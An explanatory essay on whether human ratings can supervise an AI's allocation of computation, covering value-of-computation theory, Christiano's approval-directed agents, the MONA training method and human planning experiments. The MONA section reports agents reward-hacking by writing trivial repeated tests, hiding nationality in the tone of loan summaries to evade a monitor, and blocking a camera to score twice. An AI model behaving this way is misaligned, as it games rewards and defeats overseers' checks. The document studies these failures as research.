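# Can humans meaningfully supervise how an AI allocates its own computation?

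## What a computation is worth, and what it takes to judge one

Computation allocation is an agent's decisions about what to compute, in what order, for how long, and when to stop and act. People make such decisions all day without noticing, and AI systems now make them too. A large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) may write pages of working before it answers, search the web, or run a program and read the output, and at each point it could do something else or stop. These decisions use time, electricity and money, and bad ones lead to wrong answers. A developer who wants a model to make them better needs a signal to train on, and an obvious candidate is to have people look at what the model chose to compute and rate the choice. Whether such ratings are accurate enough to train on depends on what they are supposed to measure, a question addressed by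 a theory several decades older than language models.

A traveller has found a train that leaves at eight and costs 60 euros. She could buy the ticket, or she could look at later departures, try the other station, or wait for a friend who knows the line to call back. Any of these alternatives might turn up something better or just use up the evening. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. It faces the same kind of choice halfway through a geometry problem, when its trace already contains a candidate answer. The model could give that answer, check it by putting in numbers, derive it again another way, or write a short program.

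A person supervising the traveller or the model might have to judge how much computing to do, which computation to run, or whether a computation is acceptable at all. The first two are easy to confuse. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) distinguishes them with the example of a chess player who favours a pawn move but is not sure of it. The player must decide whether to think longer or save the time for later in the game. If thinking longer is right, the player must also decide whether to spend the time on the pawn move, on a bishop move that looks like the best alternative, or on a search for moves not yet considered. A supervisor may judge the first decision well and the second badly. Acceptability is a separate question. The traveller might learn the best fare quickly by reading a colleague's email, and the model might solve its geometry problem by opening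 a file that holds the answer key. Both computations are informative and take little effort. The objection to them is unrelated to efficiency, so a theory of efficient thinking leaves it out unless someone subtracts the harm from the computation's value.

### The value of computation

Classical decision theory ignores the cost of thinking. Leonard Savage, one of its founders, noted in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could include this cost and suspected, without a proof, that the attempt would end in paradox (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*).

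*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) credits the statistician I. J. Good with distinguishing, in 1952, reasoning that obeys the axioms of decision theory regardless of the time and effort required from behaviour that takes that time and effort into account. It also credits him with applying decision theory to the control of a game-playing program's search in 1968. Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) defines the net value of a computation as the improvement in the resulting action minus what is lost through delay and effort. Horvitz and colleagues then applied this idea to a computer assistant in intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing, and the program can recommend for or against a ventilator now or continue refining its estimate of the probability that she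 is in respiratory failure. Treatment makes sense only above a certain probability. More computation is worth something if it might move the estimate across that threshold, but a patient who is in respiratory failure gets worse while it runs.

In the same year, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treated each step of a search as a decision in the same sense as an action in the world. This approach is now called metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) explains that a classical agent picks the best action, while a metareasoner picks the best computation, taking into account both the errors that computation might prevent and the resources it uses.

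De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of computation in a form equivalent to this:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | b′) ] − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) − cost(c)

Here, b is the agent's belief state, which is everything it currently expects about how its options would turn out. Each option is an action a, and its utility U(a) is how good it would actually be. E(U(a) | b) is how good the agent expects a to be, given b. Running a computation c moves the agent to a new belief state b′. The agent cannot know b′ in advance, so the outer E averages over the belief states that c might produce, weighted by probability. Each "max" picks the action that looks best, first under the new beliefs and then under the old. Cost(c) is the cost of running c, in the same units as utility. An ideal agent keeps running the computation with the highest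 value until none has a value above zero, then acts.

Converting time or electricity into units of utility requires an exchange rate, which is the amount of task reward one is willing to give up to save a unit of computation. The formula does not include this rate, so somebody has to choose it. Two supervisors who agree about everything else can disagree about whether a model thought too long because they use different rates.

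Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 4 or 14 with equal chance. B's expected worth is 9, so an agent that has to choose right away takes A. Now suppose the agent can first run a computation that reveals B's worth but uses resources worth 1. The agent switches to B if it is worth 14 and stays with A if B is worth 4. The expected worth of the final choice is (14 + 10)/2 = 12, which is 2 more than the agent would get by choosing right away. Subtracting the resources used, the computation has a net value of 1.

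If the check reveals 4, the agent has used up 1 to do what it would have done anyway, and ends up with 9 instead of 10. A supervisor who rates the computation by its result will score it −1 in this case and +3 in the lucky one, even though the agent made the same good decision both times. Over many repetitions the scores average +1, but only if the supervisor counts good and bad luck in full. A supervisor who scores a fruitless check −1 and a fruitful one 0 would teach the agent never to check.

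### Steps that pay only together

Besides relying on hindsight, a supervisor can misjudge a computation by rating it as though it were the last one. In this example, A is still worth 10, but B is the sum of two hidden parts, each worth 1 or 5.5 with equal chance. Revealing one part reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1. If that part is high, the agent expects 5.5 + 3.25 = 8.75 from B. If it is low, the agent expects 4.25. The agent takes A in both cases, so the formula gives revealing one part a value of −0.1, and a supervisor who rates it as the last computation would reject it.

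The agent need not stop there, though. It can reveal the first part and go on to the second only if the first is high. Four cases are equally likely:

| First part | Second part | B is worth | What the agent does | Gain over taking A at once | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | stops after one reveal, takes A | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | stops after one reveal, takes A | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 | reveals both, takes A | 0 | 0.2 |
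| 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | reveals both, takes B | 1 | 0.2 |

The plan gains 0.25 on average, or a net +0.10 after subtracting an expected 0.15 for the reveals. Rated separately, the second reveal scores +0.4, because once the first part has come out high there is an even chance of gaining 1, and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The second reveal therefore gets all the credit, while the first gets a penalty even though it made the second possible. An agent that learned from such ratings would never make the first reveal, so it would never reach the second.

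*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by treating thinking as a sequential decision process. Engineers use the same kind of model for a robot moving through a building, but here the states are the agent's beliefs instead of places. At each step, the agent can run a computation or stop. Each computation changes the beliefs with certain probabilities and carries a penalty for the resources it uses. Stopping ends the process and earns the expected worth of the best action under current beliefs. The full value of a computation is the expected improvement from running it and continuing in the best possible way, minus the expected penalties for every computation run along the way. For the first reveal, this is +0.10. The formula with b and b′ covers the special case in which the agent acts immediately after c.

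The full value of a computation is hard to calculate, but its benefit, before subtracting the resources used, has two bounds that are easier to calculate. It is at least the benefit of doing a single computation and then choosing immediately, and at most the benefit of perfect information. In the example, these bounds are 0 and 0.25, and the two-step plan reaches the upper bound.

The one-step shortcut still has a decent record. Although Russell and Wefald showed it to be untenable in general, their program for the board game Othello relied on it and soundly beat a standard search while examining significantly fewer positions. According to Callaway and colleagues, the shortcut is optimal when each further computation adds less value than the one before, and otherwise it stops too early. In their running example, an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and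 can run noisy simulations of the damage. One simulation may never give the manager enough confidence not to evacuate a city, while two or more could.

They also measured the loss from using the one-step rule in an artificial task where an agent predicts one of two outcomes and can first buy up to 29 noisy hints. A policy they trained on the task did 20.3 per cent better on average than the one-step rule, across the prices at which the best policy buys more than one hint. The one-step value agreed with the full value only when hints were expensive. When they were cheap, the value of perfect information carried more weight. One more line of a reasoning trace usually takes little compute, which makes it similar to a cheap hint, so a supervisor who rates traces line by line is probably working where the one-step value differs from the full value.

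### How hard the exact answer is to find

Looking ahead over every possible sequence of computations would, in principle, determine what a computation is worth. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that this is intractable in general for three problems that most real metareasoning systems contain. Their proofs assume a fixed budget of thinking time, and they left for later work the case where each computation carries a penalty.

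One problem is dividing time between tasks. For example, a newspaper might have to plan delivery routes for three cities by morning, knowing exactly how much each hour of planning would save in each city. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, the whole allocation changes, because the best plan is now to spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case. It becomes easy if each extra hour on a task helps less than the hour before, but many programs don't meet this condition because nothing improves during their set-up phase.

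Planning how to test several options before choosing one is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), even when each option allows only one test and can be worth only −1, 0 or 1. The third problem, choosing which questions to ask to find out what situation one is in, is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder still. Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate it with a robot at the edge of a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, but if it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen. The right first test depends on how many tests the robot has time for, so a supervisor who sees only the test it chose cannot tell whether it chose correctly.

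*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) reports the seemingly more encouraging result that, for a broad class of planning problems, deciding optimally when to think and when to act is at most polynomially harder than solving the planning problem itself. But the agent in Lin's model has one planning program and chooses only between running it and acting, so the model doesn't cover choosing which computation to run. Even then, Lin judges optimal metareasoning to be impractical because it takes appreciably more work than the original problem, and setting it up may require running the planner to the end, which defeats the purpose. It also requires knowing beforehand how the planner will progress. And since metareasoning itself takes time, the agent has to decide how much of it to do, which is a further metareasoning problem, and so on without end. The algorithms Lin then tests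 return to the one-step assumption, apply it afresh at every moment, and perform well.

We should therefore not expect an overseer (the person, perhaps with assistance, whose judgments serve as the training signal) to give the exact value of a step in real work. Software can't do this in general either. It is fairer to ask whether the overseer's judgments are accurate enough to improve the agent. Exact values can be computed for small artificial problems, which psychologists have also used to test the theory on people in the laboratory.

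### Measuring a step in a reasoning trace

Researchers can observe how often a language model succeeds, but the model has no table of beliefs and expected utilities for a supervisor to read. Training also relies on measuring success. Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can be an outcome-based reward, which a program computes from the final result, such as a correct answer or a passed test. It can also come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate an output, so that a limited number of human ratings can steer a very large number of attempts.

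For a single step, the corresponding quantity is its step advantage, which is how much the step changes the model's chance of reaching a given answer, before subtracting anything for the computation used. A rerun estimate measures this by cutting the trace just before the step and just after it, letting the model continue many times from each point, and comparing how often it reaches the answer. If it does so in 60 per cent of runs from before the step and 75 per cent from after, the step advantage is 15 percentage points. With 100 runs on each side, the standard error of that difference is about 6.5 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,300 runs on each side for each step measured.

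Step advantage is related to the value of computation, but the two can differ greatly. The "given answer" may be wrong, in which case a high step advantage marks a step that led the model toward that wrong answer. Even when the target is the correct answer, step advantage measures how the step actually turned out, including luck. It is comparable to the −1 and the +3 in the first example, not to the +1 that made the computation worth running.

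The comparison point also differs. The value of computation compares running a step with acting at once, whereas a rerun estimate compares having the step with letting the model continue without it. A model that continues will often do the same computation again. For example, if a problem depends on one multiplication, the model might be right 20 per cent of the time when forced to answer before it and 90 per cent of the time after it. Left to continue from before the multiplication, the model nearly always does it and is again right about 90 per cent of the time. The step advantage is then close to zero, although the step raised the chance of a correct answer by 70 percentage points over stopping. A low step advantage is therefore weak evidence of waste. Getting closer to the value of computation requires making the model answer without the reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues make roughly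 this comparison for whole traces, in a reward that also penalises length.

The rerun estimate is better than a one-step judgment in one respect, because the reruns include whatever the model does later. The estimate can therefore reflect the value of a step that helps only in combination with a later one. In the example with two hidden parts, finding that the first part is high raises the expected worth of the final choice from 10.25 to 10.5 for an agent that follows the two-step plan, even though the agent would still pick A at that moment.

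### Four questions to ask of a human judgment

Human ratings of computation range from a verdict on a whole trace to a mark on a single line. The following questions are worth asking before training on any of these ratings.

1. Does the judgment match measured value? The measurement may be an exact solution on a small problem, a rerun estimate, or the results an agent gets at a given cost after learning from the ratings. None of these is perfect, and a rating can track one of them and miss another.

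2. Do judges agree? If two careful people give the same step opposite ratings, at least one of them is wrong, or they are applying different prices of computation. Agreement alone proves little. A whole panel that judges by hindsight would unanimously mark down the computation that revealed a 4.

3. Can the judge make it before the result is known? The value of computation is an expectation, and someone who has seen how things ended must somehow set that knowledge aside. For the question of acceptability, timing matters in a more practical way, because a verdict on reading a colleague's email is of little use once the agent has read it.

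4. Does it hold up when a system is optimised against it? Training does not stay among the traces that people originally rated. It pushes the model towards whatever earns a high rating, including features that only happened to go along with good reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues point to a known case: the usual reward models built from human preferences push language models towards longer chains of reasoning, and developers have had to add corrections. A judge with a mild liking for thorough-looking work may be accurate enough on ordinary traces, and much less so on traces from a model that has spent its training finding out what looks thorough.

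## Christiano's proposal to train on human approval of each computation

In 2014 Paul Christiano, a researcher later known for training AI systems from human feedback, described what he called an approval-directed agent. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The overseer rarely has to rate anything in practice, because the agent predicts the ratings.

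Such an agent does only what looks good both to itself and to its overseer, so Christiano says its decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less capable. A chess program built this way would play the moves its overseer believes are good, which may not be the best moves. One of his ways around this limit is to have the overseer rate smaller decisions, such as how the program explores the game tree (the branching set of possible moves and replies), instead of its final move. A program makes an enormous number of these choices. Christiano argues that if it can predict what a person would say about each one after careful thought, the whole system can be much smarter than that person. His argument depends on people judging such choices well. Researchers can test this, because people sometimes steer chess engines by hand.

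How the overseer uses the rating scale also matters. Christiano imagines an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the agent drives across because doing so has an expected rating of 0.99.

The same thing can happen with a computation. Suppose a draft answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a wrong answer loses 500 points, and a check that would catch the error uses 1 point. The check prevents an expected loss of 5 points, for a net gain of 4. But if an overseer who knows the right answer gives a 1 to whichever choice turns out best and a 0 to the other, "answer now" will average 0.99 and "check" will average 0.01, so the agent will never check. Christiano suggests two remedies, preferably used together. The overseer can give high ratings to whatever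 was best given what the agent knew, and can make the ratings reflect how much is at stake.

### Approval inside the agent

An approval-directed agent has to predict ratings, and good predictions may take planning. The agent might run a calculation because it expects the result to improve its prediction. In that case it has a goal after all, hidden in the part that makes predictions. Christiano proposes choosing the internal steps by approval as well, so that the agent runs the calculation because the overseer would give a high rating to the decision to run it.

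He expects this to remove the hidden goal and also to make the agent less likely to exploit mistakes in the ratings. An overseer will sometimes give a bad action a high rating because he does not understand it, and an agent that searches for the highest rating will tend to find such actions. But under this proposal the overseer also rates the internal steps of the search, and he would reject a step such as "look for actions that the overseer will misjudge". This protection works only if the overseer recognises what a step is doing, and a step such as "try the unusual options first" might sound harmless but lead to the same bad action.

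Some critics reply that an agent choosing the most approved action is still maximising something and would have reason to trick the overseer. *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice's wiki notes on the dispute, collects Christiano's answers. One is that the overseer is supposed to be much smarter than the agent in training, which makes trickery easier to spot. Another is that the agent compares single actions instead of whole sequences, so it could deceive the overseer only through a chain of steps that each earned approval. IssaRice points out that the second answer seems to depend on what counts as a single action.

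Internal approval could also lead to an infinite regress. To work out whether the overseer would approve of something, a program must move data between registers, the small storage slots in a processor. If each of those moves needed approval first, the program could never start. Christiano accepts that approval makes no sense at this level. A program moves data because that is its next instruction, or because it is following a simple rule of thumb. Approval applies earlier, when a programmer or a training process selects instructions and rules that produce approved behaviour. He notes that goal-directed programs work the same way, since their lowest-level operations don't involve reasoning about the goal either.

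Arbital also describes a program Christiano wrote that had to choose between two optimisation methods at each step. His simple rule for choosing gave mediocre results. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels, with the option of asking him when it was unsure. The labels would be human judgments about which computation to run. An obvious alternative is to run both methods on sample cases and record which makes more progress per second. Human labels are useful only where that comparison would take too much computation, or where the programmer cares about something other than progress per second.

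### Scoring a step without seeing its result

Christiano thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He addressed this question in a February 2016 post, *Approval-directed algorithm learning*. A learned program can be viewed as a rule that repeatedly turns the current state of a working memory into the next state until an answer appears. If training rewards only the answer, it favours any internal step that helps to produce a rewarded answer, whether or not a person would understand or endorse that step. Christiano proposed that a reviewer instead score each transition between states, without seeing its result.

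In many programs, humans cannot score each computation. For example, nobody can score "write to memory location 1724", because its merit depends on what the program later does with that location, and training may change that at any time. Christiano therefore proposed writing program states in natural language, with meanings that stay fixed while the program learns.

His example is finding the length of a list. The first state might be "find the length of the list 7, 3, 9, 4", and the program might propose "find the length of the list 3, 9, 4, then add 1" as the next state. A reviewer can approve this transition, or reject one that ends with "then add 2", without knowing the length of either list or how the program will continue. Each later transition removes one more number, until the list is empty and the program only has to report the total.

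The scheme depends on locality, meaning that a reviewer can tell whether a transition is correct from the two states and their fixed meanings alone. If no transition changes the answer, the last state must have the same answer as the first, even when the list is too long for any person to read. But small error rates add up. If each approved transition is correct with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 transitions is entirely correct only about 37 per cent of the time.

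### Correct steps can still waste effort

Locality ensures correctness, but not an efficient choice of steps. For example, a program could go from "find the length of the list 7, 3, 9, 4" to "find the length of the list 5, 7, 3, 9, 4, then subtract 1". This step is correct, and the program could keep taking similar steps forever. A reviewer who checks only for correctness would have no reason to object to any of them.

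Here the reviewer could insist that the list get shorter, because its length shows how much work remains. But efficiency may depend on facts outside the two states. A program could split a list of a million numbers in half, split the halves, and so on, reaching single numbers after about 20 rounds. This is far quicker than removing one number at a time if enough processors work at once, but on a single processor it isn't. The reviewer would therefore need to know which machine runs the program.

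The earlier example, with a sure 10 from option A and two hidden parts in option B, is harder. The best plan there was to reveal the first part, then reveal the second only if the first was high. Suppose the agent stops after a low first part but continues after a high one only with probability p. Revealing the first part takes 0.1 off the payoff. There is an even chance that this part is high, in which case revealing the second is worth 0.4. The first reveal is therefore worth 0.2p − 0.1, which is positive only if p is more than one half.

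A reviewer who sees only the proposal to reveal the first part can't know p. As with memory location 1724, the merit of the step depends on what the rest of the program will do. Fixed meanings solved that problem for correctness but not for efficiency, since the reviewer can understand exactly what "reveal the first part" means and still not know whether it is worth doing.

Natural-language states partly solve this problem, because the program can write its plan into the state. If the state reads "reveal the first part, and reveal the second only if the first is high", the reviewer can work out that the plan is worth 0.10 and then score each later step by whether it follows the plan. The state would also have to record how much time is left, since the best first test can change with the number of tests still available, as in Conitzer and Sandholm's example of a robot at the edge of a gap.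 This scheme is reasonable for short plans, but with a long plan the reviewer has to judge all of it in advance, which judging only small steps was meant to avoid.

### Reasons to supervise the thinking anyway

In an exchange with Christiano and others, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor argued for supervising internal steps for a reason that has little to do with efficiency. People answering a hard question use some of their thinking to decide what else is worth thinking about. A system that predicts what a person would conclude after two weeks of work must similarly choose what to compute. Taylor argued that it would need to plan at least as competently as the person, possibly in a way that nobody understands. It might be very good at planning but only mediocre at working out what the person wants. It could then predict well in training but occasionally produce a capable plan for the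 wrong objective. Taylor saw internal approval as an attempt to keep the planning understandable to people.

Christiano agreed that predicting intelligent behaviour takes something goal-directed, and that leaving it to emerge from a brute-force search makes matters worse. But he wanted research to start with systems that people could already build, including ones that learn how to think through reinforcement learning, while his opponents expected the worst difficulties to come from techniques not yet invented. Taylor also thought that many prediction tasks need only simple planning. A weather program could use a neural network to pick which simulations to run, and training could reward the network according to how much each simulation changed the program's accuracy, without an overseer having to approve anything.

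Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried a version of locality with people, called factored cognition, on tasks that included reading comprehension. Each participant receives one small question with little of the surrounding context, can hand sub-questions to other participants, and combines their answers. The group works like the list program, with people carrying out the transitions. Factored cognition involves a lot of human judgment about computation, because each participant decides what the group will compute next. But a correct final answer shows only that the sub-questions were good enough, not whether other sub-questions would have led there with half the work.

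Christiano and Ought later shifted from training a model to imitate the participants towards training it on approval. In 2022 Ought argued more broadly for supervising process instead of outcomes, by building systems out of steps that people understand and judging those steps directly. This approach is most appealing for work such as long-range planning, where the outcome arrives too late to train on. People have labelled large numbers of solution steps in mathematics, but that is an easier setting because the final answer is available as a check.

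Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, revisited approval-directed agents in 2026. He rejects the training methods that Christiano developed to build them and doubts that those methods would ever produce very powerful systems, but he sees some promise in the basic idea. An agent that maximises a person's future rating has a reason to deceive or brainwash that person. If the agent instead relies on the person's current judgment of its plans, a plan to brainwash them gets a poor rating and the agent drops it.

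Byrnes sees two obstacles. The first is that there are too many plans for humans to rate. A person considers several a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and useful AI labour would involve billions or trillions. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, which may be wrong where it matters. The second obstacle is that the overseer may not know enough to judge a plan. An AI trying to invent new technology might consider exploring a physical effect that the overseer has never heard of, and neither the overseer nor a faithful imitation of the overseer would know whether it was worth pursuing.

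Byrnes's evidence that the idea can work comes from human pride. Someone who admires an honest person may refuse to lie, even when the lie would never be discovered, because they imagine that person's approval as they decide. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this leads to a safe design. He also acknowledges that the admired figure may be long dead, or a cartoon character, and could not have judged ideas in string theory. Imagined approval can therefore rule out a line of thought as unacceptable, but it can't help predict which line of thought will be productive.

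### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval of individual steps into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

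r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximises this sum one step at a time. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent learns a plan of two or more steps that scores well but that its designers would not want. Under MONA, a step that sets up a later trick gets no reward for doing so unless the overseer happens to estimate that the step improves future prospects.

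In the first of three environments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second, fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had found a shortcut. On a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1 to 5, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. A reviewer who checks only for correctness will pass ten copies of one correct test, just as they will pass the list program that keeps adding a number and subtracting 1.

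In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while income minus expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The agent scored +1 for matching the rewarded decision and −1 for a mismatch, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent beat this score, even though a monitor penalised references to nationality and found almost none. It had learned to write more favourable summaries for Welsh applicants than for English ones and to use the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored near 0.4 with or without the swap.

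The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the round when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. With accurate forecasts, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera.

None of these experiments used human approval. In the two language tasks, the approval came from fixed copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the exact value of each position for a well-behaved agent and added random noise to imitate an imperfect overseer. With more noise, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, a range of look-ahead distances gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera. This is encouraging about random mistakes, but human mistakes about computation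 are unlikely to be random. A reviewer who always treats the current step as the last one will undervalue every first reveal, and collecting more such ratings will not average out the error.

Christiano's original proposal allowed the overseer to use hindsight, and one further test is relevant to that choice. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the approval rating with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision from the summary. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through tone again, this time to influence the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer beforehand. In this strict form of approval-based training, the rating ignores what happened afterwards, so the overseer's foresight is the only source of long-term planning in the reward.

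They also prove that one-step training produces the best possible behaviour if the forecasts equal the true future value under that behaviour. If the forecasts instead equal what some expert would go on to achieve, they prove that the trained agent does at least as well as that expert.

The second guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In the example with two hidden parts, an expert who always picks whichever option looks better at the moment would still pick A after one reveal. The forecast for the first reveal is therefore 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, against 10 for choosing A immediately, so the agent learns to skip the reveal and does exactly as well as the expert. But if the agent sometimes practises from a position where the first part is already known to be high, the second reveal has a forecast of 10.4 there, and the agent learns to make it. If the overseer then bases new forecasts on the agent's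 improved behaviour, the forecast for the first reveal rises to (10.4 + 10)/2 − 0.1 = 10.1, and a second round of training teaches the agent to make that reveal too. Repeated rounds can find plans that the first overseer would have rejected, which fits Christiano's hope that one approval-directed system could help to oversee its successor. Each round, however, requires forecasts about an agent whose behaviour has just changed.

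The steps in the language experiments were large, such as a full set of tests or a full summary, and raters judged the finished work, not decisions about what to think about next. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, whereas Christiano pictured billions of small decisions a second. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because it can reduce performance. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an agent trained on their approval would have had little reason to play it or search the branch containing it.

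## How people choose their own computations

Approval-based training relies on the overseer to predict which computations will be worth doing. People constantly make such predictions about their own thinking, and if they choose their own computations badly, there is little reason to trust their ratings of a machine's. These choices are hard for psychologists to study because thinking leaves few traces. Someone who has just picked a holiday route may have considered two alternatives or twenty, and often can't say which.

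### A planning game with visible steps

A game called Mouselab-MDP gets around this by having people plan through clicks on a screen. The player chooses a route for a cartoon spider through a web, with a gain or loss at every stop. These payoffs start out hidden, and the player can click on a stop to reveal its payoff in exchange for a fee or a short wait. Each click stands in for one thought of the form "what would I get if I went there?" The screen also shows everything the player has found out so far, so researchers know the player's belief state and can compute the value of each available click, including the value of later clicks it might lead to.

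The psychologists who built the game ran four experiments with it. In the first, 95 people played 25 rounds in which every stop was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 with equal chance, and each click was followed by a three-second wait. Players could click only on stops next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. A web like this has only eight routes, but it can be explored in more than 2.7 billion orders. On average, players earned 4.94 points a round more than random clicking would have earned, and 0.92 points less than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks. They achieved about five sixths of the possible improvement over random clicking.

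The comparison is good evidence about which computations people choose, but much weaker evidence about whether they do the right amount. A three-second wait has no fixed worth in points, so the researchers had to use each player's own clicks to estimate how many points avoiding a wait was worth to that player. A hasty player and a patient one can therefore both come out as near-optimal, because each is judged against a different estimate.

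In this web, the best strategy is mostly to keep investigating the route that looks best so far. Players did this on 81.5 per cent of their clicks, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking. They were worse at deciding when to stop. It is best to stop mainly when the leading route is well ahead of the runner-up, because another click is then unlikely to change the choice. Players took the size of the lead into account, but only about a third as strongly as they should have.

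The one-step rule, which values each click as though it were the last, scored poorly in this game and also predicted people's clicks poorly. This suggests that when people plan for themselves, they make some clicks because of the later clicks those could lead to.

The second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large payoffs could occur. The best strategy was to check every first stop when large payoffs could occur only there, but to follow one route to its end before trying another, ignoring small losses on the way, when they could occur only at the last stop. Players changed their clicking accordingly. In the third experiment, 291 people could click on any stop at any time, and most started at the ends of the routes when the biggest payoffs were there.

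In that experiment, when all stops were alike, the best strategy could begin with either a first or a second stop, yet people strongly preferred to start near the spider and work outwards. They clicked on a stop whose predecessor was already visible 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the best strategy. This preference hurt their performance very little. In the fourth experiment, 93 people planned road trips by typing in city names to look up hotel prices, and they showed the same preference. They went against it on 7.2 per cent of look-ups, more often when the benefit of doing so was greater.

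These results reflect well on human judgment, but the conditions were favourable. Revealed payoffs stayed on the screen, so players didn't have to remember them. The webs were small, moves always had the expected effect, and players got dozens of practice rounds with immediate scores.

### Learning how much to plan

To test whether people plan the right amount, an experimenter has to set how much they lose by planning. In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, He, Jain and Lieder (2022) deducted either 1 or 5 points per click. Each stop was worth between −6 and 6 points in the low-stakes version, and −1,000, −100, −50, 50 or 100 points in the high-stakes version.

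The value of a click depends on the stakes. Suppose a player clicks to reveal one stop and then immediately picks a route, going through that stop if its payoff is better than average and avoiding it otherwise. At low stakes, the click improves the route by 2 points on average, so it is worth making at a fee of 1 but not at a fee of 5. At high stakes, it improves the route by 160 points on average, mostly by helping the player avoid the loss of 1,000, so either fee is trivial. The players had only minimal instructions and 35 rounds to work this out.

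On average they did. The number of clicks rose over the rounds at high stakes and fell at low stakes. The fee made a clear difference only at low stakes, where it ought to matter most. Individuals varied a good deal more than the averages suggest:

| Stakes | Fee per click | Average clicks per round | Players whose clicking moved the right way | Moved the wrong way | No clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
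| High | 5 | 5.58 | 16 | 11 | 23 |
| High | 1 | 5.69 | 26 | 6 | 14 |
| Low | 5 | 0.64 | 27 | 0 | 20 |
| Low | 1 | 2.59 | 9 | 8 | 33 |

He et al. recruited 208 people, 52 for each version of the game, and excluded 15 who never clicked. Of the remaining 193, 78 adjusted how much they planned in the right direction and 25 in the wrong one. The most worrying are the 17 who planned less and less at high stakes, where planning was most worthwhile. The true number of failures is probably higher, because the count leaves out the excluded players. Comparing the group sizes shows that eight of them were playing for high stakes.

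However, the table shows which way players changed, not how close they were to the optimum. A player who began by revealing nearly everything and then sensibly cut back would count as moving the wrong way, and one who got it right from the first round would show no trend.

He and colleagues then asked what kind of learning would produce these records. For 137 of the 193 players, the best fit was a family of models that directly adjust the tendency to click based on each round's result after fees. The main alternative, in which people learn to predict what each click is worth, fit fewer players. In the low-stakes version with low click fees, the players who went the wrong way, of whom there were only eight, also seemed to adjust too sharply after each round, swinging between too many clicks and too few. A later analysis, *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023),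 reanalyzed click records from earlier experiments in which people had gradually learned planning strategies suited to each kind of web.

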